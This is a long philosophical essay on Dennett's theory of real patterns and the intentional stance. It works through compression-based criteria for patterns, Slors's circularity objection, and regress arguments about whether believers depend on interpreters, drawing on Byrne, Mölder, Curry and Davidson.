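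Even if Dennett is right about Ella, she is still an agent. Jones and Brown both predict her behavior by ascribing beliefs and desires to her, and disagree only about which ones. So it may be a fact that someone has beliefs even if there is no fact about exactly what they are.

### Fodor, Davidson, Rorty and Churchland

Dennett compares his view with those of four other philosophers, who all agree that talk of beliefs is very useful for predicting what people do but disagree about why.

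Jerry Fodor thinks that we can predict people's behaviour by attributing beliefs to them because there are sentences in their brains, written in a "language of thought". On his view, behaviour is like the dot frames in Daniel Dennett's "Real Patterns", in which a tidy process produces a perfect pattern and noise then obscures it. His view also implies that if neuroscientists found no such sentences, there would be no beliefs.

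Dennett replies that a tidy pattern can come from an untidy process. He made new frames by scattering black dots thickly around five positions and more thinly between them. He then placed a small window, three dots high, at random on the frame and changed the dots inside it to match the majority. After many repetitions, fairly sharp edges appeared, although no step in the process specified an edge. Dennett suspects that language sharpens beliefs in a similar way. The state of someone's brain is very complicated, but she has to describe it in separate words, which make it look more definite than it is.

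Donald Davidson also allows for rival interpretations of the same person, but he compares them to Fahrenheit and Celsius, two scales for reporting the same temperature. Dennett thinks this comparison makes the disagreement look too trivial, because Jones and Brown expect Ella to do different things, while switching from Fahrenheit to Celsius doesn't change what weather anyone expects.

According to Dennett, Richard Rorty thinks the pattern exists only in the eyes of the beholders. Perhaps people find one another predictable only because they keep encouraging one another to think so. Dennett answers that astrologers encourage one another too, and although people have got rich by selling horoscopes, nobody has done so by betting on the patterns in them.

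Paul Churchland expects neuroscientists to find a pattern so much better than the one we describe in terms of beliefs that we will stop thinking beliefs exist. Dennett accepts that this could happen. But a description that treats less as noise tends to be harder to use, and a description of individual neurons might be hardly any better than a bit map.

Dennett calls his view "mild realism", though he declines to say whether it is really realism or a kind of instrumentalism, the view that beliefs are only a useful device for making predictions. Engel (1995), in *Le « patternalisme » de Dennett*, objects that if beliefs are good abstractions because they are useful, we still need to know whether "useful" means only that the predictions succeed, or that beliefs correspond to something independent of us. He also complains that Dennett avoids explaining how the pattern of beliefs relates to anything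 physical.

Dennett has an answer to the worry that beliefs on his view would have no effects. Suppose a restaurant puts a "Free Lunch" sign in its window. The sign will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, where fewer people would understand it, and changing the lettering would matter much less than changing the meaning. So we can change what people do by changing what they believe. But the example leaves Engel's question open, because it doesn't show what in the brain the belief depends on.

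### What the observer contributes

Which patterns we notice depends a great deal on us. The bars in frame B are easy to see, but if we cut the same 900 bits into groups of four and wrote each group as a single character, hardly anyone could tell the result from a random series. Training also matters. Expert chess players can remember a position from a real game after a glance, but do much worse when the pieces are placed at random. Beginners find both equally hard to remember. A creature with different senses might notice patterns that we can't.

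We also decide how much noise to tolerate. Someone who needs an exact copy of frame A has to list every exception. Someone who only needs to know that it is bar code with 25% noise can treat A and C as the same. A third person may not care about the noise at all. We also choose which data to describe, such as the cells of a Life grid or only the moves of the game it is playing.

Once we have chosen the data, however, it isn't up to us whether a shorter description of them exists. Frame D would have one even if nobody had ever looked at it. In the terms of the first section, a pattern needs no actual observer. Whether this ends the regress of interpreters is a separate question.

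Dennett still holds that a pattern is "by definition" something that could be recognised, and that it has a "loose but unbreakable link to observers or perspectives". This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a pattern can be real even if nobody could ever come up with the shorter description. For example, a computer's "random" number generator is a short program, so a long enough series of its numbers has a very compact description, but someone who saw only the numbers might never suspect that one exists.

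In "Pattern and Being", John Haugeland argues that if a pattern were just whatever somebody recognised, nobody could recognise one wrongly. So whether someone has recognised a pattern correctly must depend on the thing itself. But Haugeland thinks the standards for correct recognition come from the larger pattern rather than from its elements. For example, a listener may rightly hear a mumbled sound as a "t" because of the word it belongs to, though it would not pass for a "t" on its own. If beliefs are like this, compression alone can't account for them, because an interpreter who ascribes a belief must also have standards for what would count as a mistake. Dennett's rules about what a creature *ought* to believe are standards of this kind, and the arithmetic of the dot frames doesn't supply them.

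### Are patterns too cheap?

The length of a description depends on the language we write it in. We could invent a language in which a single symbol means "print frame F", and F would then have a very short description. Does this mean anyone can make a pattern real by choosing the right language?

Dennett's criterion depends on the choice of language much less for people than for his own example, the frame of dots. Suppose two programming languages can each express any computation. We can write a program in the first that translates from the second, so the shortest description of any data in the first is longer than in the second by at most the length of the translator. That length is the same however much data there is. It hardly matters for a record of everything a person does in a year, but it could easily exceed the 120 bits we saved on a frame of 900 dots at 25% noise.

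No single language can make everything simple either, because there are too few short descriptions. In any language, fewer than one in 500 possible frames can have a description that saves ten bits or more, and fewer than one in 500,000 can have one that saves twenty or more. To shorten the description of F, we have to lengthen those of other frames.

A more serious problem is that a description meets the criterion just by being shorter than the bit map, which is often very easy. If we recorded the position of Dennett's lectern every minute for a year, we would have more than half a million identical entries. "It wants to stay where it is, and acts accordingly" is much shorter than that list, so by the letter of the criterion the lectern's desire is a real pattern. But "it stays where it is" is shorter still. Beliefs and desires can mark out agents only if describing something in terms of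 them is better than the other ways of describing it.

McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, goes further and argues that every pattern is real. We can split any set of data into any pattern we like and a remainder, which we then call noise. Scientists routinely do this. In a single set of sea-height measurements, oceanographers attribute a huge bulge to the Earth's rotation, "hills" and "valleys" to uneven gravity, and smaller differences to such things as tides and winds. Which of these counts as the pattern and which as noise depends on the purpose.

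McAllister doesn't think compression can separate real patterns from the rest. Suppose a pattern with a genuine cause gives the shortest description of some data. If the same cause operated in different surroundings, the noise would be different, and a pattern with no particular cause might give a shorter one. So he thinks giving the shortest description can't be what makes a pattern real. He also thinks every pattern is evidence of something in the world, since the world causes every part of the data.

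This is a good objection to anyone who thinks that a pattern is real only if a distinct structure in the world causes it. Dennett doesn't think that, as his second set of frames shows. He says only that a pattern exists *in some data*. Most of the ways McAllister can split a set of data don't shorten its description, so for Dennett they aren't patterns. But Dennett then has to accept that something might show the pattern of an agent in one set of data and not in another. For example, we have little reason to mention someone's beliefs when we describe an hour of her sleep, but plenty when we describe a week of her life.

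### Stricter criteria

In 2007, the philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross proposed a stricter definition, which requires a real pattern to be *projectible*, meaning it must support predictions about cases nobody has observed. It must also carry information about something more economically than a bit map, and there must be no simpler real pattern from which a physically possible device could work out the same information. This definition excludes the lectern's desire, because we can work out everything about the lectern's position without mentioning it.

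Their definition also limits the observer by what physics allows any computing device to do, rather than by what human eyes and brains can do. McAllister objects that this uses current science to decide what exists, when the point of looking for patterns was to find that out.

Others have noticed that the definition lets in patterns with useless padding. Suppose the data are a thousand random digits followed by the same thousand again. We can learn a lot about the data from the first three hundred digits. If we add two hundred digits of nonsense to them, we can learn just as much from the result, and nothing shorter than it would give us all the data, so it passes the test too. The remedy is to reject a pattern if a simpler one provides all of its information about the data.

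Ladyman has since turned the idea into a general account of what exists. In *Patterns All The Way Up*, he holds that "to be is to be a real pattern", and that this applies to people and galaxies as much as to beliefs. He warns that the Game of Life is misleading in some respects, because it has a single lowest level of description that settles everything else, and the only way to find a glider is to look at the cells. But in science, a real object normally shows up in several independent ways. Some physicists accepted atoms only when very different methods of counting them gave the same answer. This resembles Bennett's demand that a desire should tie together otherwise unrelated behaviour.

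People are also prone to see patterns that aren't there. A research brief from the Santa Fe Institute mentions a clearly spurious case, the brain scan of a dead salmon that won a team an Ig Nobel prize. In an interview, *Daniel Dennett on Minds, Patterns, and the Scientific Image* (Carroll, 2020), Dennett said similarly that a machine learning system run for long enough will find patterns even where there are none. His test for a real pattern was whether you could make money by betting on it. This test is closer to Ladyman and Ross's account than to a bare comparison with the bit map, because you won't make money by betting on a pattern that merely fits old data.

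In *Really Real Patterns* (2022), the philosopher Tyler Millhouse instead measures how difficult it is to interpret a physical system as having a given pattern. If the system really has the pattern, a short program can do the interpreting. Someone might claim that a boulder is playing chess and offer a table matching each tiny change in the boulder to a move. The table would have to contain the entire game, so the chess would be in the table rather than in the boulder. For the chess computer in the Life world, the same short set of instructions for reading gliders as moves would work for every game. This test would also help with marionettes and people, since it measures how much of a pattern the interpreter has supplied.

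None of these proposals quite explains what the word "real" adds. Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, raises this problem although he is one of the idea's main defenders. He had earlier argued that physicists accept something as real when theories that mention it are good at explaining and predicting. A fluid, for example, is a pattern in the behaviour of atoms, and studying water on a large scale would be practically impossible without talking about fluids. But someone who thinks fluids are only a useful fiction would make all the same predictions as someone who thinks they are real. It is hard to say what the two disagree about, so realism about patterns may be hard to distinguish from the instrumentalism that Dennett hoped to leave behind.

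Wallace thinks the answer lies in the mathematics. Physicists can show that, under the right conditions, the equations for atoms approximately yield the equations for fluids. That result doesn't depend on what anyone finds useful. How we describe it in words, including whether we say that there "are" fluids, is partly a matter of convenience. He is cautious about applying this outside physics, where theories depend much more on ordinary language. It would be especially hard to apply to beliefs because, as he says of cognition generally, we have at most fragments of a comparable derivation.

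## Whether the intentional stance can be explained without using belief and desire

Dennett explains what a believer is in terms of the intentional stance, and explains the stance in terms of beliefs and desires. Someone who didn't already know what a belief was could go back and forth between these explanations without finding out.

Marc Slors argued in 1996 that this leaves Dennett unable to say what it is to adopt the intentional stance. He raised the question again in *Interpretivism and the Meaning of Mental State Ascriptions* (2015), where he remarked that Dennett doesn't even seem to recognise the problem.

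### Slors's argument

Dennett claims that we can discern beliefs and desires only from the intentional stance. Slors infers that these concepts have no use outside the stance, and that we understand them only because we can adopt it. If so, we can't use them to explain what adopting it is. We could define the stance as whatever lets us discern beliefs and desires, but that doesn't explain how it does so. Defining it as a way of predicting behaviour doesn't distinguish it from the physical stance and the design stance. Slors concludes that Dennett has no informative account of the stance.

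This is a definitional circle. It would remain even if we knew where the first interpreters came from and could always tell who had beliefs.

How much harm the circularity does depends on what Dennett wants to explain. If he only wants to say which things have beliefs, he can rely on his readers to know how to ascribe them. The tennis umpire's rule is circular too, but a spectator can still use it to tell which balls are out. Many philosophers also want a theory of belief to explain how beliefs came to exist in a world of physical things, and an explanation that takes the concept of belief for granted doesn't answer that question.

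### From discerning beliefs to understanding "belief"

The argument is weakest where it moves from how we detect beliefs to how we understand the concept of belief. People can detect radon, a gas with no colour or smell, only with instruments. But "radon" doesn't mean "whatever the instruments detect", and someone who has never seen such an instrument can still wonder whether there is radon in her cellar.

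Slors could reply that belief differs from radon, which has a nature that chemists discovered and can describe without mentioning detectors. Dennett doubts that many of our everyday concepts of the mind pick out anything with such a nature. In a passage that Mölder (2018) quotes in *Mind Re-ascribed*, Dennett contrasts water and gold with dust. Scientists could never discover that dust was really something else, because we already know all there is to being dust. He also holds that being predictable from the intentional stance is all there is to having beliefs, and this stronger claim supports Slors better than his claim about discerning.

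What it takes to have something may differ from what the word for it means. Mölder, himself an interpretivist, points out that having a house involves complicated legal and social facts that go beyond what a house is. Similarly, he thinks that people have whatever beliefs we can correctly ascribe to them, but he denies that this is what "belief" *means*. People use the word competently without knowing anything about interpretivism. Being ascribable also couldn't distinguish a belief from a desire, since we can ascribe both.

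If Mölder is right, Dennett can use the ordinary word "belief" to describe the stance, and then use the stance to say which things have beliefs. This blocks Slors's argument as it stands. But Dennett then needs an account of how the ordinary word gets its meaning, and he can't appeal to what speakers believe and intend. An interpretivist would have to explain those beliefs and intentions by interpretation, which would make the account circular again. Mölder recognises this and hopes to explain meaning through patterns in how people use words, described without any mention of minds, but he only hints at how this would work.

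Slors suggests that saying John believes Amsterdam is the capital of the Netherlands implies that he would behave in certain ways in certain situations. For example, he would say "Amsterdam" if someone asked him for the capital, and point to it on a map. If we could list all these behaviors and situations without mentioning beliefs or desires, the explanation would no longer be circular. But John will say "Amsterdam" only if he understands the question and wants to answer it truthfully. If he were a spy pretending never to have heard of the Netherlands, he would say something else.

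Mölder raises a related problem. What a belief would lead someone to do depends on what else is in his mind. So on Slors's view, "John believes that it is raining" would mean something different whenever John's other beliefs and desires changed.

### The stance as a social practice

Slors also offers a more ambitious remedy, based on Hutto and Satne's proposal in *The natural origins of content* (2015) about how minds first came to represent the world. Hutto and Satne reject the assumption that intentionality always involves *content*, a claim about how things are that could be true or false. They think there is a more basic kind of intentionality without content, which they call *ur-intentionality*.

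A frog flicks its tongue at a passing fly because natural selection shaped its ancestors to respond to flies this way. Its response is directed at the fly, and would be even if nobody had ever described a frog. But on this view the frog doesn't represent the fly *as* food, or as anything else, because it has no concepts for contrasting food with other things, so Stich's question about what a frog ought to believe doesn't arise.

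Animals are, in Jesse Prinz's phrase, "set up to be set off" by certain things around them. Humans can also set each other up to respond to things. According to this proposal, which Kiverstein and Rietveld (2015) summarise and then criticise in *The Primacy of Skilled Intentionality*, this greatly expands the range of things people can respond to and makes it possible for them to learn a language. A child learns from other people to shake an outstretched hand, to use a spoon, and eventually to answer questions.

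Slors holds that adopting the intentional stance is one of the things people learn to do together. Wilfrid Sellars imagined a community whose members recognised patterns in each other's behaviour but hadn't yet begun to ascribe beliefs and desires. When they began, they became much better at predicting one another. On this view, we can explain the stance by describing what people do when they talk about beliefs and desires. Suppose Ann puts her bins out a day early. Her neighbour says that she thinks it's Tuesday, and expects her to be surprised when nobody collects them. If he then hears that she is going away in the morning, he withdraws what he said. A full description would cover when people say such things, what they infer from them and when they withdraw them.

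Slors admits that this description might be extraordinarily difficult to produce. It also could not use the concepts it is meant to explain. Ann's neighbour might say the same words as a joke, or while rehearsing a play. The natural way to exclude these cases is to say that he doesn't mean it, but that describes his intentions. Perhaps a longer record of what he and Ann do would exclude them, but Slors gives little reason to be confident of this.

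The account of learning is also incomplete. A standard objection is that children couldn't learn a language unless they already had thoughts with content. Hutto and Satne answer that ur-intentionality is enough for children to start learning. But Kiverstein and Rietveld point out that this doesn't by itself explain how humans came to live in groups whose members shape each other's behavior, although they think it makes the problem easier.

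Kiverstein and Rietveld also doubt that there are two kinds of intentionality. A tick waits on a branch until it smells butyric acid from a mammal's skin, then drops. A girl who has learned to ride a bicycle keeps adjusting her balance without thinking about it. Both respond to what matters in their surroundings, and the girl can tell whether she is doing it well, but neither is making a claim that could be true or false. They think truth matters only in some human activities, such as science and law, and that these activities call on the same kind of skill as the girl's.

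In *Being Clear on Content*, Coelho Mollo (2015) raises a different objection, that the proposal has no place for states that have content but do not qualify as beliefs or desires. An animal's memory of where it buried its food might be one.

### Can other animals take the stance?

A drawback of Slors's remedy is that only humans can adopt the intentional stance, since only they take part in the practice. Dennett thinks that many other mammals and some birds adopt it too. He wrote in 2006 that animals that move need to tell the motion of another animal from the rustling of leaves. In his view, some can also anticipate what the other animal will do, and judge whether it has seen them yet and whether it wants to eat them.

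Slors considers the restriction to humans an improvement because it lets him explain the stance by describing something we know people do. But a deer that keeps still until a wolf looks away seems to do more than tell a wolf from a swaying branch. If we say the deer isn't taking the stance, we need another name for what it is doing, and we will have to explain that name too.

Slors also objects that Dennett takes the stance towards thermostats, which have no part in our social life. This objection is much weaker, because people who learn to talk about each other's beliefs also say that the thermostat "thinks" the room is too cold. A description of their practice could include this even though the thermostat doesn't take part in the practice.

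### The stance as a procedure

Dennett's comparison with astrology suggests a way of avoiding the circle without restricting the stance to humans. His definition of "astrological systems" isn't circular, because we can explain how to cast a horoscope from someone's time and place of birth without mentioning such systems. If we could give similar instructions for taking the intentional stance, it wouldn't matter whether a person, a deer or a machine followed them.

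In a very simple version, a program receives a record of a mouse's surroundings and of its movements so far. It also has lists of possible goals and information states. A *goal* is a rule that gives each outcome a score. An *information state* is a set of ways the surroundings might be. For each pair of a goal and an information state, the program works out which movement would score best on average across the set. It keeps the pairs that fit what the mouse has done and uses them to predict what the mouse will do next.

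Suppose a large piece of cheese and a cat are by the left mousehole, and a small piece of cheese is by the right one. One possible goal gives 2 points for the large piece, 1 for the small piece and −10 for meeting the cat. If every situation in the set has the cat on the left, going left scores −8 and going right scores 1, so the program predicts that the mouse will go right. If none of the situations has a cat, going left scores 2 and going right scores 1, so the program predicts that the mouse will go left.

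Now suppose the mouse goes left. It may avoid cats but not have noticed this one, or it may have noticed the cat and like cats, with a score of +10 for meeting one. The program can separate these possibilities if we move the cat to the right-hand hole, in plain view, and run the test again. A mouse that avoids cats will go left for the large piece of cheese, whether or not it notices the cat. A mouse that likes cats will go right, for a score of 11.

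We can then say that the mouse believes there is no cat if the pair that best predicts its behavior has an information state with no cat in it. The instructions never mention belief or desire.

The program would work just as well if we called its "goal" the scoring rule and its "information" the set, though the original names may sound like desire and belief. A list of scores can exist without anybody wanting anything. "Information" is the more misleading word. A tree's rings carry information about its age because the number of rings varies with the age, but information in this sense doesn't explain how a belief could be false. The program's sets do allow for false beliefs, because a set can leave out the way things actually are.

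Bennett similarly treats desire as one kind of goal, and belief as one kind of a broader state he calls *registration*. But he thinks we also need a theory of when it is right to explain behaviour by its goal. Without one, he says, the intentional stance only expresses a liking for a certain way of talking, "a kind of dim poetry".

The program doesn't contain such a theory. Since some scoring rule will fit anything the mouse does, the result depends on which rules are on the list. Dennett would choose them by considering the mouse's interests, but to avoid circularity, "interests" must mean something other than what the mouse wants. It could mean what keeps the mouse alive, or what natural selection has favoured in its ancestors. Or we could allow any rule but count its length against it, as we did with the exceptions in the dot frames. We have to make the same choice when we design algorithms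 that infer goals from behaviour. None of these options uses the concept of desire, so they avoid the circularity, but they may disagree about what the mouse wants, or whether it wants anything.

The program is also much too simple to interpret people. It would need further instructions for the boy at the lemonade stand, who wants to give the right change but gets his sums wrong. Mölder, in *Belief*, doubts that anyone could complete these instructions. He contrasts beliefs with boulders, which are defined as rocks more than 25.6 centimetres across, so we can identify one by measuring it. To ascribe a belief, we have to fit together what someone does, what is affecting her, her background and her other mental states, and how these fit together differs each time. Mölder calls the skill this takes "uncodifiable" and concludes that we can't do without an interpreter.

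He gives little argument for this. Chess players can't fully explain how they recognise a promising position either, but programs can evaluate positions very well. Engineers might likewise train a machine to ascribe beliefs as well as people do, without writing down how people do it. That would show that a machine can take the intentional stance. But it wouldn't answer Slors unless someone could also describe what the machine was doing without saying that it was working out what people believe and want.

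## Whether agents can depend on interpreters who are agents themselves

A description of the intentional stance that didn't mention beliefs or desires would answer Slors, but we could still ask what makes the person taking the stance an agent.

Kriegel raises a similar question about intentional states when he argues that interpretivism leads to a regress or circularity. His argument can plausibly be reconstructed as follows, though his own premises may differ. Anna believes that it is raining only because the best interpretation of her includes that belief. That interpretation needs an interpreter, say Ben, who has to judge that she believes it is raining. But his judgement is also an intentional state, so he makes it only because the best interpretation of him includes it, and that interpretation needs an interpreter too.

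The series of interpreters may go on forever, return to someone already in it, or end with someone whose ability to judge doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. If it ends, interpretivism is false of that last person, and we would want to know why it should be true of Anna.

This is a constitutive problem, and it is the harmful kind. Ben's judgement makes Anna a believer, so if he can't judge anything, she can't believe anything. His case therefore differs from that of the postman, who just happens to have received letters himself. Kriegel's argument is about intentional states rather than agency, but on Dennett's view agents are the things that really have such states, so without believers there are no agents.

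### Three systems that interpret each other

A small made-up model shows what goes wrong with the rule that something is an agent if and only if some agent interprets it. The model has three systems, *a*, *b* and *c*. The first two interpret each other, *a* also interprets *c*, and there is no other interpretation. We assume that we can tell which system interprets which just by watching how they work, perhaps because *a* and *b* each run something like the program that interpreted the mouse.

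Only *b* interprets *a*, so *a* is an agent if and only if *b* is. Only *a* interprets *b* and *c*, so each of them is an agent if and only if *a* is. Of the eight ways to divide the three systems into agents and non-agents, the rule allows only two, one in which all three are agents and one in which none are. We therefore can't tell whether there are any agents, even though we know everything about who interprets whom.

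The rule never guarantees that there are any agents. However many systems there were, the rule would still be satisfied if none of them were agents, since no agent would then interpret anything. In some cases, the rule implies that there are none. Suppose *b* stops interpreting *a*. Then *a* has no interpreter, so it isn't an agent, and neither are *b* and *c*, which only *a* interprets. The same is true of any finite group without a circle of interpreters, so a finite world can contain agents under this rule only if it contains such a circle.

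We could settle whether *a*, *b* and *c* are agents by adding that *a* is an agent because of how it works inside. It would follow that *b* and *c* are agents too. But then interpretation isn't what makes *a* an agent, and if *b* works the same way inside, it doesn't need an interpreter either.

### Would a possible interpreter be enough?

The model's rule requires actual interpreters, but Dennett requires only a possible one. The pattern in the thing's behaviour exists whether or not anyone interprets it, so perhaps we never have to ask about the interpreter.

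Slors defends interpretivism by arguing that when we say a man did something out of jealousy, we mean that it came from a state that would have produced certain other behaviour in other circumstances. Whether that is true doesn't depend on anyone who interprets the man, and perhaps nobody will ever find out. Slors concludes that we can regard interpretability as a feature of the man's behaviour alone.

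Mölder replies that this account no longer needs interpreters. The man's jealousy consists in how he would behave, and interpreters merely find it useful to draw attention to it. Mölder calls this kind of view *revelationism*, because on such a view interpretation only reveals mental states that people have independently of being interpreted. Byrne makes the same distinction. Suppose someone claimed, implausibly, that believing snow is white is just being disposed to produce the words "snow is white". We could make the theory sound like interpretivism by adding an Ideal Interpreter who knows everyone's dispositions and reads their beliefs off them. But we could leave her out, because the dispositions alone would determine what people believe.

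The interpretivist faces a dilemma. If we can leave the interpreter out of the explanation of agency, then nobody's perspective makes anything an agent. If we can't, then her judgements are part of the explanation. Since she is only a possible person, we don't need to find an actual interpreter for every agent, but we can still ask what would make it true that she judged anything. An interpretivist would have to answer that a further possible interpreter would ascribe the judgement to her.

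Dennett seems to want something in between. *Why dispositionalism needs interpretivism* (Curry, 2023) quotes him as saying that the patterns are "there to be detected" but also "composed partly of our own 'subjective' reactions to what is out there".

A definition of agency can refer to an interpreter without being circular. Some berries are poisonous to dogs but not to birds, so whether a berry is poisonous depends on which animal eats it, but the animal doesn't have to be poisonous itself. Similarly, we could define an agent as anything that a certain kind of device would predict best by assigning it goals and information. Agency would then depend on a perspective, in the sense that a different device might pick out different agents. But the device would not have to be an agent, and the explanation would end with a description of how it works.

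This defeats the constitutive charge if we can describe the device without mentioning beliefs. But we then have to choose a device. We can't choose the one that is right about which things are agents, because its classifications are what make them agents. If we choose the one that works most like a human being, we need to explain why human habits of prediction should determine whether a bacterium is an agent.

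### A formula that was never a definition

Interpretivists could instead deny that they were trying to explain what makes someone a believer. They may have meant only that what people believe always matches what an Ideal Interpreter would say they believe. Byrne takes Dennett and Davidson to hold such a view, and compares it with the claim that something is good if and only if an Impartial Observer would judge it good. Philosophers call such accounts *judgement-dependent*. On these accounts, we can know just by thinking about it that the best judgements on some subject match the truth.

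The formula about goodness does not define "good", which appears on both sides of "if and only if". It also doesn't specify which side is more basic. Perhaps a kind act is good because the observer would approve of it, or perhaps she would approve of it because it is good.

The two formulas differ, however, because the one about goodness allows the Impartial Observer to be a fairly bad person, while the Ideal Interpreter must have beliefs.

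Even a modest formula like this could be useful. Byrne uses it to argue that two people can't differ in what they believe unless they or their surroundings differ physically. The Ideal Interpreter would surely interpret two physically identical people in physically identical surroundings the same way. Since her verdicts match the facts, the two people must have the same beliefs. This argument doesn't require reducing beliefs to anything physical.

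Read this way, interpretivism relates agents to interpreters much as an exchange rate relates pounds to dollars, so it isn't viciously circular. But it no longer explains what makes anything an agent. Dennett can't easily accept that, because he claimed that predictability from the intentional stance is *all there is* to being a believer.

Byrne also argues that the formula is false. He imagines people whose beliefs make them give off rays that confuse any interpreter nearby. We can't ask what she would have concluded without the rays, because without them these people would have had different beliefs. A more ordinary problem is language. An interpreter has to understand the people she interprets, but we can't just give her their language, since that would assume facts about what they believe. And Byrne sees little hope of proving that an idealised version of himself, moved to China, could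 learn Chinese by everyday methods.

He then considers a weaker formula, on which the interpreter may miss some beliefs but is right about every belief she ascribes. Suppose a man looks at a cup in good light, says there is a cup on the table, and reaches for it when the tea is ready. He clearly seems to believe that there is a cup there, but he might think he is the victim of a clever illusion and be pretending to fall for it. The interpreter could rule this out only by knowing what he would have done in other circumstances, and she can't learn all of that by watching what he actually does.

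Byrne discusses the version closest to the question about agency in a footnote. It sets aside particular beliefs and says only that something is a thinking being if the Ideal Interpreter would judge that it is. Byrne connects this with Alan Turing's proposal that a machine that could convince a questioner it was thinking would be thinking. He grants that there may be no convincing counterexamples to the formula, but he suspects that it appeals to people in the same way as the notorious old argument that there are other minds because you are surely a clear case of another mind. Even if the formula is true, it doesn't explain why anything thinks, just as a smoke alarm that never made a mistake wouldn't explain why there was smoke.

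### Ordinary people and their models

Curry (2021), in *Interpretivism without judgement-dependence*, and his critic Poslajko both use a dilemma from Byrne about whose interpretation determines what someone believes. If it is an ideal interpreter's, that interpretation may have little to do with how people actually interpret each other. If it is an ordinary person's, she apparently can't make mistakes, because people have whatever beliefs she ascribes to them.

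Mölder tries to find a standard in between. He says that people have whatever mental states are *canonically ascribable* to them. A canonical ascription fits the available evidence together coherently, and nobody would need to revise it if someone actually made it. He argues that it doesn't have to be as good as an omniscient interpreter's, because if it did, we could get each other's beliefs right only by luck. He accepts that a community that understood people very differently, for example by explaining everything they did by states of their souls, could canonically ascribe different states to them. He thinks we should prefer whichever way of understanding people allows more canonical ascriptions.

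Since you can have a belief without anyone ascribing it to you, Poslajko asks in what sense beliefs depend on interpretation. Mölder answers that having a belief is very undemanding, because it consists only in a certain description being true of you, and that "lightweight facts call for a lightweight form of constitution".

This makes the regress less of a problem. "Anna believes that it is raining" and "somebody could canonically ascribe that belief to Anna" may just be two descriptions of one situation. If so, we can keep adding descriptions forever without harm, as we can with the apple that is bound to redness. But then the situation itself, including what Anna does and what is happening around her, makes all the descriptions true.

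Mölder would not accept this conclusion, because he thinks that ascribing a belief, unlike measuring a boulder, always takes an interpreter. But he also says that a possible interpretation is enough for having a belief. If nobody has interpreted Anna, something other than an interpreter must settle which interpretation of her would be canonical. So we may need an interpreter to find out what Anna believes, but Mölder hasn't shown that Anna needs one to believe it.

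Curry requires actual interpreters. He draws on a theory that each of us has mental models of what people with various beliefs are like. In his view, to believe something is to fit somebody's model of a person who believes it, whether or not anyone judges that you fit it.

On this view, an interpreter can still be mistaken. George wants to impress his new boss, Nadia, so he pretends to be an ethical vegetarian. He complains to her about factory farming and refuses meat when she is around, and she concludes that he thinks eating meat is wrong. But according to Nadia's own model, someone who thought so would also refuse burgers when she wasn't there, and would mean what he said about the farms. George doesn't fit the model, so he doesn't have the belief.

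People's models can differ, however. Curry's *Interpretivism and norms* (2020) describes a churchgoer who has said she isn't sure about Easter but who attends mass every Sunday. Her deacon takes her at her word and concludes that she doesn't believe Jesus rose from the dead. Her priest thinks taking part in the life of the church is the surest sign of belief, so he concludes that she does believe it. The deacon and the priest agree about everything she does, thinks and feels. Curry suggests that both may be right, each relative to his own model.

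One objection is that humans must have had beliefs before any of them could have models of believers. Curry replies that when we imagine early humans, we can't help applying our own models to them, and relative to those models they did have beliefs. If we set our models aside, he says, we can just as easily imagine that early humans merely had dispositions to act, think and feel in certain ways, and that these became beliefs only when people started to interpret each other.

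Poslajko grants that Curry has explained how people can be wrong about each other's beliefs. But he thinks "model-dependence" is only a name for the relation between models and beliefs that Curry needs to explain. Someone who thinks beliefs are sentences in the brain could agree that we use models to ascribe them, and add that the models are an imperfect guide to the sentences. Someone who thinks there are no beliefs could also agree, and call the models useful fictions. It also isn't enough to show that the truth about what somebody believes is relative to a model. Some philosophers hold that the truth of statements about the future is relative to the context in which we assess them, but it doesn't follow that the people assessing them create the future.

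Curry answers by comparing beliefs with nutrients. If no animal had a digestive system, a peach would still contain the same chemicals, but there would be no reason to call any of them nutrients. Similarly, people would have the same dispositions without interpreters, but nothing would group some of those dispositions as a belief. Two people can believe the same thing and be disposed to behave quite differently, so something must explain the grouping. Poslajko prefers to say that having a belief is just having the right dispositions. Curry asks what makes them the right ones. If the answer is that a single brain state produces them all, we might as well say that the belief *is* that state.

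Curry's question is a good one, and Poslajko admits that his own alternative still needs work. But the comparison doesn't quite support Curry's claim that the interpreters have to be actual, because a peach on an island without animals would still nourish any that arrived.

A stomach can make a peach nutritious without being nutritious itself. Whether an interpreter can similarly make someone an agent without being one depends on whether the interpreter can have a model without having beliefs. If Nadia's model of vegetarians consists of beliefs about what they are like, she has it only if she fits somebody's model in turn, and the account is circular.

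Curry's own terminology suggests a solution. He distinguishes the *attitudes* that people ascribe to each other in everyday life from the *cognitive states* that some scientists consider working parts of the mind, and he is an interpretivist only about attitudes. If Nadia's model is a cognitive state, she can have it without anyone interpreting her. The first people with such models could then have made themselves and everyone around them believers, even though there had been no believers before.

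This defeats the constitutive charge, but it concedes a lot, because some states in people's heads would then represent other people without an interpreter's help. A critic could ask why having such states isn't enough to make someone an agent. Curry's account is also about belief in particular. Early humans hunted, hid from predators and looked after their children. If those count as actions, early humans were agents before anyone had a model of a believer, and agency doesn't depend on interpreters.

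### Agents who arise together

Davidson rejected the assumption that there has to be a first believer. He held that creatures come to have thoughts by responding to each other and to the same things around them, a process he called *triangulation*.

Davidson's argument, which Byrne quotes and criticises, begins with a child who is learning the word "table". When she says it, the table is one cause of her saying it, but so is the light reaching her eyes. Davidson thinks her word refers to the table because the table is the cause her response shares with ours. If she were the only creature around, he thinks, there would be no answer to whether she was responding to a table some distance away or to something at the surface of her own body. He insists that the problem isn't just how anyone could *find out* what she means. In a passage that Curry quotes, he concludes that there is "no propositional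 thought without communication".

Byrne finds it absurd that, on Davidson's view, there is no answer to what Byrne means by "chair" if nobody ever overhears him saying it. Davidson could reply that if somebody had interacted with Byrne, they would have taken him to mean chairs. But then a possible companion is enough, and the argument that we need an actual one fails.

Even if Davidson is right that thinkers need company, the example doesn't show how two creatures could *both* start to think in this way, because the adults teaching the child can already think. Curry describes triangulation as something two interpreters do by reflecting on their own beliefs, each other's beliefs and the objects those beliefs are about. Creatures without beliefs could only react to the table and to each other's reactions, and Davidson says that this isn't enough to have a concept.

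We can still use the three systems to state his idea without a circle. We can call a group *closed* if every member has an interpreter who is also a member, and say that something is an agent if and only if it belongs to a closed group. The group of *a* and *b* is closed because they interpret each other. It stays closed if we add *c*, because *a* interprets *c*. So all three are agents, and we can no longer conclude that none of them is. The definition of a closed group doesn't use the word "agent". The agency of *a* and *b* depends on who interprets whom in the group as a whole, not on each other's agency. Similarly, a belief might owe its justification to the system of beliefs it belongs to.

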